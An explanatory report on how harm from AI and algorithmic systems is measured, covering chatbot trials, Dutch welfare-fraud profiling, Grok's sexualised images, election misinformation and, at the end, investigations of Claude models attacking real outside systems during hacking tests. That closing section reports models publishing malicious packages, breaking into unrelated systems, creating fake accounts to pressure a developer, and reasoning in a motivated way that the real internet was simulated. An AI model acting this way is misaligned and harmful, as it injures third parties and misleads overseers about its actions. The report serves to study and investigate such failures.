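The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot for four weeks, and put another 104 on a waiting list. On a depression scale that runs to 27, scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The researchers reported an effect size of about 0.85 standard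 deviations, which is large by the usual conventions.

The true effect is probably smaller, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and some of the gap may come from the hope and attention that any treatment brings. Although the result shows that a chatbot can help people who are ill, it doesn't show that a general one such as ChatGPT does, because clinicians helped write Therabot's training material and staff monitored its conversations for safety.

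In a newer trial of ordinary advice, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but they were no better or worse off than the people who had talked about hobbies. This is mildly reassuring about a single conversation but provides little evidence about the effects of months of them.

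### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Surveys reach far more people than trials, but they can't establish cause and effect. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, found that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't.

An invented example shows how this could happen even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Out of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely. Half of those 200 try an AI friend, compared with a tenth of the other 800.

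| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI friend | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Don't use one | 100 | 720 | 12% |

Users are more than four times as likely to be lonely as non-users, even though the chatbot has changed nothing. If it then relieved the loneliness of 20 of the 100 lonely users, 44% of users would still be lonely, and a survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

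The survey is evidence against the common fear that AI friends have already replaced human ones for most of these users. About a third of the young people had used AI as a companion, but only about 7% lacked a strong in-person friendship. Even if all of that 7% had used an AI companion, nearly four in five users would still have had a strong in-person friendship.

Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people several times to see whether loneliness usually rose before they started using an AI friend or only afterwards. An earlier rise would be hard to blame on the chatbot. A later one would strengthen the case against it, though a move to a new school, for example, could still explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

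### Rare harm in a trial of 981 people

A trial can find no average effect even if a chatbot seriously harms a few people. Even if none of the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had suffered a crisis because of ChatGPT, the rule of three used for fatal crashes shows that the true rate of such crises could be as high as 3 ÷ 981, or about 0.3% over four weeks. Among 800 million users, that would be 2.4 million people.

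Larger trials would be of limited help, because researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to a chatbot they suspect of making them worse. But OpenAI changes its safeguards often, and could introduce each improvement to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest. If users with the new safeguard showed fewer signs of crisis than those without it, that would be evidence that the old version had been doing harm, or at least failing to prevent it. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's records to make that comparison.

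## How is harm to a group established after a government system has failed?

A government can order its own agencies to open their records, while outside researchers often depend on a company's goodwill to see its records. Investigators had that access in two Dutch scandals. In one, a student finance agency checked students with a migration background for fraud far more often than others. In the other, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits.

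### How DUO chose students to check

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to June 2023 the Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays the grant, looked for false claims in four stages:

1. Software gave every recipient a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Younger students, vocational students and those registered close to their parents scored higher. This was a simple points system, not a model that learned from data.
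2. DUO staff went through the resulting list by hand and chose whom to visit.
3. A contractor visited the address or questioned the neighbours.
4. DUO read the contractor's report and decided whether the student had misused the grant. If so, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

DUO could not have noticed a disparity in its own statistics because it held no data on ethnic origin, but lawyers noticed one in court. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports a survey in which 32 lawyers said that 367 of the 376 students they had defended had a migration background. The survey gave good reason to investigate, but it did not measure the disparity, because another 38 lawyers shared no information and nobody knew the origins of the students who were checked but never went to court.

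### Measuring a disparity without knowing anyone's origin

The education ministry hired the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) used neighbourhood as a substitute for origin, comparing students from areas where many residents have a migration background with students from other areas. It applied the American four-fifths rule but inverted the impact ratio, because being selected was the harm. It found the clearest bias in the manual selection, but called it only "plausible" because the neighbourhood data was an approximation.

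Comparing neighbourhoods instead of groups tends to make a disparity look smaller, because neighbourhoods are mixed. Suppose an agency checks 6% of students with a migration background and 1% of the others. If the first group makes up 60% of students in one neighbourhood and 10% in another, the agency checks 4% of students in the first neighbourhood and 1.5% in the second. The ratio between the neighbourhoods is about 2.7, although the ratio between the groups is 6.

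Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation that DUO had hired, later obtained better data. DUO supplied records on more than 300,000 students to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which has records of where residents and their parents were born. The office counted how many students of each origin reached each stage. It released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for groups of more than ten people. The auditors could therefore compare groups without learning any individual student's origin.

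Here a "non-European background" means that the student, or at least one parent, was born outside Europe. The share of this group that staff selected for a check is

(students selected × group's share of them) ÷ (all recipients × group's share of them)

For 2014 this gives (2,810 × 63.2%) ÷ (248,650 × 22.0%), or about 3.2%. The rate for students of Dutch origin was about 0.5%. The table shows the 2014 results for each stage, from Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024).

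| Stage | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% | |
| High risk score | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Misuse found | 86.3% | Not reported |

The figures cover every student who received the grant on 1 February 2014, so the gaps can't be due to an unlucky sample. However, Algorithm Audit could not rule out errors in the DUO records behind the figures.

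### Software or staff?

The software doubled the disparity without using origin, because two of its three criteria were closely linked to origin. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. Students with a non-European background also more often lived close to their parents. The third criterion, age, worked in their favour because they were older on average, but not by enough to offset the other two.

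Most of the disparity arose after the software had assigned the risk scores. If staff had checked the same share of both groups within each risk category, the ratio would have stayed at around two instead of rising to 6.2. The 2019 results show the same pattern. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score that year, yet staff selected them 3.6 times as often. The 0.9 figure slightly understates the disparity in the software's scores. The calculation counted students whose parents' address was unknown separately, and many of them had migrated themselves. The Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among the high scores.

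Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Part of the gap may be due to the working instructions, which ruled out visits to student houses, where, according to PwC, students without a migration background are heavily overrepresented. Algorithm Audit did not investigate how the manual bias arose. PwC could not reconstruct the staff's choices because they had largely worked alone and without routine quality checks.

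The findings of misuse are harder to interpret. Going by the totals for 2014, DUO found misuse by about 60% of the students with a non-European background whom it checked, but by only about 17% of the other students it checked. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mostly to excessive checking, but this doesn't explain why there were more findings per check. Staff may have picked stronger cases from this group, the contractor and DUO may have judged its members more harshly, or misuse may really have been more common.

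Random checks could distinguish between these explanations, because every student would have the same chance of a visit. DUO had drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017. They were too small to compare misuse between the groups, but they still discredited much of the points system. Age and type of education had too little predictive value to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

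### Repayment without individual proof

Those results mattered legally because a rule that disadvantages one group can be legal if there is a good enough reason for it. The government concluded in March 2024 that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and apologised. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority also judged the use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful.

In November 2024 the education minister, Eppo Bruins, decided to reverse every fine and recovery that resulted from the old selection process since 2012. His letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (Ministerie van OCW), explains why individual students did not have to prove anything. DUO had obtained its evidence through discriminatory selection, so courts would probably exclude it, as a court in Overijssel had just done in one student's case. DUO had no other evidence, and it could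 no longer check where a student had lived in, for example, 2014.

About 10,000 students will get their money back, at a cost of €47 million plus €14 million for administration. They include students of Dutch origin and some who deliberately cheated. Bruins called repaying the cheaters undesirable but saw no lawful way to keep their money, since nobody could now tell them apart from the innocent. The individual cases were therefore decided on evidence about the group, although that evidence could not show which students DUO would have left alone under a fair process.

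The reversal did not compensate people whom DUO had visited and cleared. In April 2026 the government accepted liability for harm to them too, according to Ministerie van OCW (2026). It plans to offer about 12,000 of them €500 each. The roughly 10,000 people whom DUO had penalised can either accept €2,000 plus interest, on top of their repayment, or make an individual claim. Those who claim individually must prove their losses and may receive less than the flat offer.

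The flat sums settle many claims quickly, but they don't measure what each student went through. Many students say the penalty caused mental health problems, for which €2,000 may be far too little. But the scheme is expected to cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration, even with flat sums. Assessing every case individually would cost more and take longer.

### The childcare benefits scandal

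Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks their claims later. From 2013 it used a learning model to score applications, and officials checked those with high scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and found that officials had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

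The recovery rules made a check ruinous. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €10,000, and the parent owes the other €2,000 but pays only €1,500. A proportionate rule would cut the benefit in line with the €11,500 spent, and the parent would repay about €417. The tax authority instead treated the whole claim as invalid in such cases, so this parent would have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

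Establishing harm to a group includes working out how much came from the model and how much from the rules. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 parents without Dutch nationality, a biased model selects 100 for checks, while an unbiased one would select 50. Half of those checked have underpaid by €500.

| | Reclaim everything | Reclaim in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model, 100 checks | €500,000 | €21,000 |
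| Unbiased model, 50 checks | €250,000 | €10,000 |

Removing the bias would halve the loss, and changing the rule would cut it by 96%. These reductions add up to more than 100% because much of the loss depended on both causes, so nobody can divide it into a software share and a legal share. An investigator can still say that, in this example, a fairer rule would have prevented more of the financial damage than removing the bias. To fill in the table for real families, the investigator would have to know which checks the model had triggered.

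In the real scandal too, the rules probably did more of the financial damage than the model. The compensation scheme covers benefits going back to 2005, eight years before the model was introduced. Many of the best-known victims came to the authority's attention through a fraud team's investigation of childcare agencies, not through a risk score. But unequal treatment is a harm in itself, even for a parent who was checked and had to repay nothing. The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that passed the law and the courts that upheld its harsh application. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

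### From 232 families to more than 40,000

In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families caught up in the investigation of one agency. By early 2021 the figure usually given was about 26,000 parents, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Most of the harm had already happened by 2017, but the count rose as officials widened the definition of a victim to include parents caught up in similar investigations, and then other parents whom the tax authority had treated too harshly. The count also depended on parents coming forward, and nearly 70,000 applied.

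At the end of 2020, when thousands of parents were waiting for individual decisions, the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Officials could award it after a short "light test" instead of reconstructing the full file. A parent who had repaid €5,000 therefore got the same first payment as one who had lost a home. The parents' children receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age. The first payment brought quick relief to many. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but those claims require individual assessment, which has taken years.

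### Did the scandal put children in care?

To examine whether the debts had led the authorities to take children from their parents, Statistics Netherlands (CBS) matched the list of victims with records of children in care. It found that 1,675 of the nearly 60,000 children of affected parents, just under 3%, had been placed in care, according to GGZ Totaal's *Toeslagenaffaire 1675 uithuisgeplaatste kinderen 555 zijn nog steeds niet thuis*. Some of them would have gone into care even if the tax authority had not pursued their families. To estimate how many, researchers needed to compare them with other families.

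Affected families were on average four times as likely as other families to have a child placed under supervision or guardianship, according to the justice inspectorate's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2023). But they also differed from other families in ways that matter for child protection regardless of what the tax authority did. For *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), CBS therefore looked for unaffected families that resembled them in demographic characteristics, household, education, economic position and use of care services.

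An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Of 10,000 affected families, 400 have a child placed under supervision.

| Compared with | Rate in that group | Expected cases | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other families | 1% | 100 | 300 |
| Families with a similar background before the first demand | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Families with similar debts and household problems afterwards | 3.5% | 350 | 50 |

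The first comparison counts problems that families already had as harm from the scandal. The last underestimates the harm. If a demand for €30,000 leads to debt and a divorce, comparing that family with others that are in debt and divorced removes part of the harm researchers are trying to measure. They can reduce this problem by using information from before the first demand. Even that information may already reflect some harm, because the tax authority sometimes stopped a family's benefit before it asked for money back.

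Unrecognised victims can also distort the comparison. Statistics Netherlands used a list of recognised victims dated May 2022, when many parents had not yet been recognised. Any harmed parents who had not come forward would have looked unaffected, making the two groups appear more alike than they were.

The study found that affected families had not faced child protection measures more often than similar unaffected families, and Statistics Netherlands at first concluded that the scandal had not led to more such measures. It withdrew that conclusion in January 2023 after criticism. The numbers were too small to support it, particularly for children taken from home. The statisticians could tell for only some affected families whether a measure had come after the first demand, so they had to leave out the rest.

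A real effect on rare events is easy to miss. If 2,000 affected families would normally have 20 children taken into care and actually have 26, chance alone could explain the difference. But 26 cases are also compatible with a long-run average from 17 to 38, so the scandal could have nearly doubled the risk. The government told parliament that the study could not determine how many children had gone into care because of the scandal.

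Interviews produced a different kind of evidence. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) had planned a second study to explain why these families came into contact with child protection, and that study followed the histories of 20 of them. A later official inquiry heard many parents and children in confidence and concluded that the wrongful demands had played a large part in the families' problems, and so in the removals. It also found that many removals would have been unnecessary if someone had noticed the debts and stress behind those problems.

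That last finding is based on comparing what happened with a world in which the demands still arrived but social workers responded better, whereas the statisticians compared it with a world without the demands. Findings from both comparisons can be true of the same child. The interviews are convincing evidence that debt contributed to some removals, but we can't use them to estimate how many, because people who agree to talk are not a random sample.

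### What the inquiries found in the files, and how long it took

A bias audit of DUO's selection rates would have revealed the disparity but not who knew about it. PwC's 52 interviews and review of about 3,500 documents showed that in February 2010, before the system was fully in use, officials knew it mainly picked vocational students with names that did not sound Dutch. A handover note from June 2010 included a remark that misuse seemed more common among minorities, but a later version that month omitted the remark. In 2013 staff recorded "a certain prejudice" in the contractor's reports. As far as PwC could establish, nobody corrected the bias.

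PwC used these records to hold the ministry and DUO responsible for failures that no statistic could reveal, such as starting without a proper risk analysis and never evaluating the results. However, two former ministry employees refused to take part, and some of the original analyses no longer existed because their retention period had expired.

Students described harm that was not in the files. Selection rates don't measure how inspectors behaved during a visit, such as whether they were polite or went through someone's wardrobe. The ministry and DUO invited about 5,000 of the students they had checked to talk, and 83 took part, across 11 meetings. Some said they had felt defenceless against the state, and for many this was one of their first dealings with it. Too few students took part to show how common this feeling was, but the meetings led DUO to change its instructions for home visits.

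The inquiries did not settle whether governments should use such systems. A state commission set up after the childcare scandal advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and named DUO as an example, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The education ministry is nevertheless working on a new risk model, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026). The ministry lacks enough reliable data to validate a model because past checks covered a skewed selection of students. DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023, which should gradually provide better data. Amsterdam avoided part of this problem by testing a welfare fraud model before adopting it, and dropped the model when the trial showed bias.

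Establishing the disparity took less than a year after journalists exposed DUO's checks in June 2023. PwC reported in January 2024, and Statistics Netherlands delivered its totals that May. Compensating students is taking much longer. DUO began repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish them in 2028, with the last individual claims for damages running until 2030. A student whom DUO wrongly fined in 2012 could therefore wait 16 years for repayment.

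## How is harm estimated when it is spread across a whole society?

Some harms are too small to report or even notice in each instance, but the damage adds up across a society. Nobody can list the people harmed in this way, whereas Dutch officials could eventually list the students and parents their agencies had harmed. A tool that rates single incidents, such as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, misses this kind of harm.

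Suppose a fault in an AI pricing tool overcharges 50 million shoppers by $3 each. Few of them would complain, and a single $3 overcharge would hardly be news. Yet the total is $150 million, which would reach level 4 out of 5 on the Delphi study's severity scale if someone recorded it as one incident. The shop could add up the overcharges from its sales records. Outsiders rarely have complete records, so they have to estimate the total from a sample, or find out how many people encountered a faulty system and how it affected them.

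### From 20,000 images to three million

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photos of real people into sexualised ones. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. It produced about 4.6 million images of all kinds in 11 days, too many for anyone to look through. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, therefore drew a random sample of 20,000 and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The estimate takes two steps:

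share = 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65%

total = share × all images = 65% × 4.62 million ≈ 3 million

Another random sample would have given a slightly different share. The 95% margin of error for a share is

1.96 × √[share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size]

which here is about 0.7 percentage points, or 31,000 images either way. The formula contains the size of the sample but not the number of images it came from. A sample of 20,000 would give almost the same margin for the share if Grok had made 46 million images.

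CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, so the estimated total is a little over 23,000. Chance affects this estimate more because the count is small. The Poisson method used for crashes gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

### Who judged the images

The margin of error covers only chance variation in which images were sampled. CCDH classified the images with the help of AI, and the margin does not account for mistakes in that step, which a bigger sample would not correct. If the system caught every sexualised image but also wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, the true share would be 61%, and the total would fall by about 180,000, six times the margin of error.

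The estimate depends even more on how "sexualised" is defined. CCDH's definition included images of people in sexual positions or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes a separate estimate by The New York Times. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images of women and the other judged whether they were sexual, and then people checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that sexual images of women made up at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or at least 1.8 million.

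The two totals differ by 1.2 million, about 40 times CCDH's margin of error, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The Times counted only women, covered fewer days and meant its figure as a minimum. A third count fits the lower figure fairly well. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 Grok images from around the turn of the year, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which puts women in minimal attire at about 43% of the total. However, most of the days in that sample came before the period the Times covered.

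Estimating a total from a single day's count is riskier. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that rate, it would have made 1.8 million such images in 11 days. But no single day can represent the whole period, because Grok's output was changing fast. It posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge and 14 times as many in the next nine.

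The difference between a total of 1.8 million and 3 million matters little for most purposes. Individual complaints, even taken together, would not have revealed harm on either scale.

### How many people, and compared with what?

CCDH counted images rather than victims. It also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did when he shared an image of himself in a bikini. A later AI-generated summary on OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), omits this caveat and describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

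The number of people affected is unknown, because one person can appear in many images. At its peak in 2023, a leading forum for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 of them, showing 3,800 people, or about 11 videos each. At the same ratio, 3 million Grok images would show around 270,000 people. This figure is only an illustration, because the forum's victims may have been very different from the everyday X users who appeared in some of the Grok images.

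It is easier to set bounds on what would have happened otherwise. Even if every image in the nine days before the surge had been sexualised, the Times's lower estimate would still imply an increase of about 1.5 million sexualised images. Some users might otherwise have made such images with other tools, but Grok posted its images publicly on a large social network, where the victims and people who knew them could come across them.

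X and xAI did not answer the Times's requests for comment. X had already limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it said it would stop its Grok account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users make images privately and outside researchers can't sample them.

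The estimates were published on 22 January, after Britain, India, Malaysia and the US had begun the first official investigations. A US House committee included the Times article in its documents for a February hearing. A total helps regulators judge how serious the failure was, though they don't need one to decide whether a single image is illegal. A second sample, classified in the same way, could also show whether the company's restrictions had worked. Classification errors would distort that comparison less than they distort the total, because they would affect both samples.

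X could count much of what outsiders have to estimate, since it can see every request and the photo that came with it. Outsiders have only the data they can collect, and Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems.

### Wrong answers about voting

Each Grok image of someone who had not consented was a harm in itself. A chatbot's mistake about an election, however, harms a voter only if the voter relies on it, and testing the chatbot can't show whether anyone did.

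Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, consultants for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services about 63 close races. The services were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, according to the group's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

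Only 5.9% of the chatbot answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day, for example. A registration deadline that is a week too early is wrong, but it does the voter no harm. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more dangerous. Even then, a voter who relied on them could still vote, because Michigan lets people register in person through election day.

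Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done some of its research through an API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR, IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. This reply is reasonable, but the comparison was internal and would have been more convincing if IFPG had published it.

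The objection matters more for Claude's reputation than for the overall rate. If Claude gave a seventh of the answers and was really as accurate as ChatGPT, that rate would fall from 13.9% to about 10.6%.

Other tests in 2026 produced very different rates. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, to be mostly accurate, about 92 to 95% of the time. But *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can still be accurate, so part of the difference probably comes from how the answers were marked.

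### Why the percentages don't give a number of lost votes

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Multiplying this by the 13.9% error rate does not show that AI misinformed 3% of adults about voting, because the 21% includes people who only planned to use AI.

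However, the 21% is the share who asked or planned to ask about candidates and issues, while the 13.9% is the error rate for voting logistics. Only 12% had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and even that may overstate actual use. In a survey of 5,273 people reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), just 8% of adults said in October that they were using chatbots for any information about the 2026 elections.

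A better calculation would start with the 12% and the 5.9%, but it would still need two more factors:

votes lost = people who ask × share misled × share who act on the answer × share of those who lose their vote by it

The table applies this to a million adults. The first two rows use the published figures, and the percentages in the last two are invented.

| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
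|---|---|---|---|
| Ask AI how to vote (12%) | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Get a misleading answer (5.9%) | 7,080 | 7,080 | 7,080 |
| Act on it without checking | 354 (5%) | 2,124 (30%) | 4,248 (60%) |
| Lose their vote | 7 (2%) | 212 (10%) | 1,274 (30%) |

The highest result is 180 times the lowest, and the test and the polls give no reason to prefer any one result. The closest figure for the third factor is the 75% of people in the British trial who said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice, but that figure may not apply to polling dates, which a voter can check in a minute.

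The second row is uncertain too. The 5.9% depends on how many answers IFPG took from each service, but voters' exposure depends on which services they use. If nine in ten questions about voting went to ChatGPT and one in ten to Claude, about 12% of the answers would be wrong or outdated. If the proportions were reversed, 31% would be. The companies could supply the real proportions from their logs.

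The formula also leaves out what people would have done without AI. If a search engine would have misled 4% of the 120,000, chatbots misled 2,280 more people than search would have, but if it would have misled 8%, they misled 2,520 fewer. IFPG's published findings do not include such a comparison. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over AI, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

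Voting advice raises a similar problem. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all of them declined at first. After two or three more prompts, which often said the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates. This shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail for real voters. Anthropic said that such requests appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one September week, while in Labow's poll 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide how to vote. Both figures can be right, because a person may have hundreds of conversations with a chatbot and ask about voting in only one.

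Some of the damage from AI answers about voting may never be recorded as a wrong date or a lost vote. AI Democracy Projects warned in *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) that "hundreds of small mistakes" could together make voting seem so complicated that people give up. A voter who stays home for that reason may not be able to identify any one answer as the cause.

### Measuring what people did

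Surveys may not be able to measure the last step, which is whether a wrong answer stopped someone from voting. People who turned up on the wrong day would know they had done so, but might not remember where they got the date. The effect may also be too rare for a survey to detect. Using the middle guess in the table, a survey the size of Van Green's would be expected to include about one person who had lost a vote.

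Researchers can instead compare people's behaviour with and without the AI system. In a natural experiment, chance or an unrelated decision determines who is exposed. If an outage took a chatbot offline in some states on the last day of registration, researchers could check whether more or fewer people registered there than in similar states. The comparison fails if the groups already differed. For example, Greene found that the language of a question affected whether Google offered an AI answer, but a comparison of English and Spanish speakers would also pick up every other difference between them.

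*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) measured real behaviour in March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary above their search results were less likely to click through to other websites than people who didn't see one. Each missing click is trivial, but a website can lose much of its audience when many people don't click. The finding is also relevant to the third factor in the formula, because a voter who doesn't click is less likely to see the official page that would correct a wrong date.

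It is less clear how much of the difference the summaries caused. Google doesn't show them at random, and they may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading. Google could measure their effect by withholding them from a random share of searches.

A chatbot company could go further and test the effect on voting itself. It could randomly choose half of the users who ask how to vote, give them a link to their state's official election page, and then check public voter records to see who voted in each half. Under the middle guess, about 0.18% of those who ask lose their vote because of wrong answers. If the link prevented all of those losses, and about half of the users normally vote, the company would need roughly 1.25 million people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The largest chatbots may have enough users for that, but matching their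 accounts to voter records would create a privacy risk. An independent body could do the matching and release only totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for the Dutch students.

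## How do investigators find out why an AI model caused an incident?

Investigators can replay some AI failures. If they have a full record of what a model read and did, they can restart it just before the harmful step, change one detail and see whether it does the same thing again. This comes close to showing what would have happened if that detail had been different, although a replay never quite matches the original event.

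Investigators can also use logs, which show what the model did and in what order. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The instructions and test settings show what people asked the model to do and what it could access. Training records may show where a behavior came from, but usually only the developer has them.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used nearly all of this evidence in 2026, after Claude models had attacked real outsiders during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The testers had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by released models.

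Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching about 141,000 session records. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

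In September Anthropic published a much longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down.
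- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

In a separate case, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, and its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it.

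Investigators can calculate how often models failed in the UK AISI cybertesting incident because the number of test runs is known, which is unusual. AISI reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found unsanctioned action against outsiders in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If those 43 are among the 122, other models did so in one of the remaining 79.

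### Why the written reasoning was not enough

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake, because their reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

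One experiment seriously weakened the July explanation. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response that the original had received from outside systems, with each response shown on its own. The copies classified 79% of the responses as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly done so in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original often didn't address the question. But that doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original had described the responses as part of a simulation 72% of the time.

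AISI's researchers found the same bias by examining the model's arguments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), they asked models whether the software developer was real and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. Mythos 5 argued, for example, that the developer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers' projects contain one. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, when it really was 2026. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

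Investigators can't rely on asking the model to explain itself, because its answer depends on how the question is worded. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 27% of its answers, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tools produced text indicating that it was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

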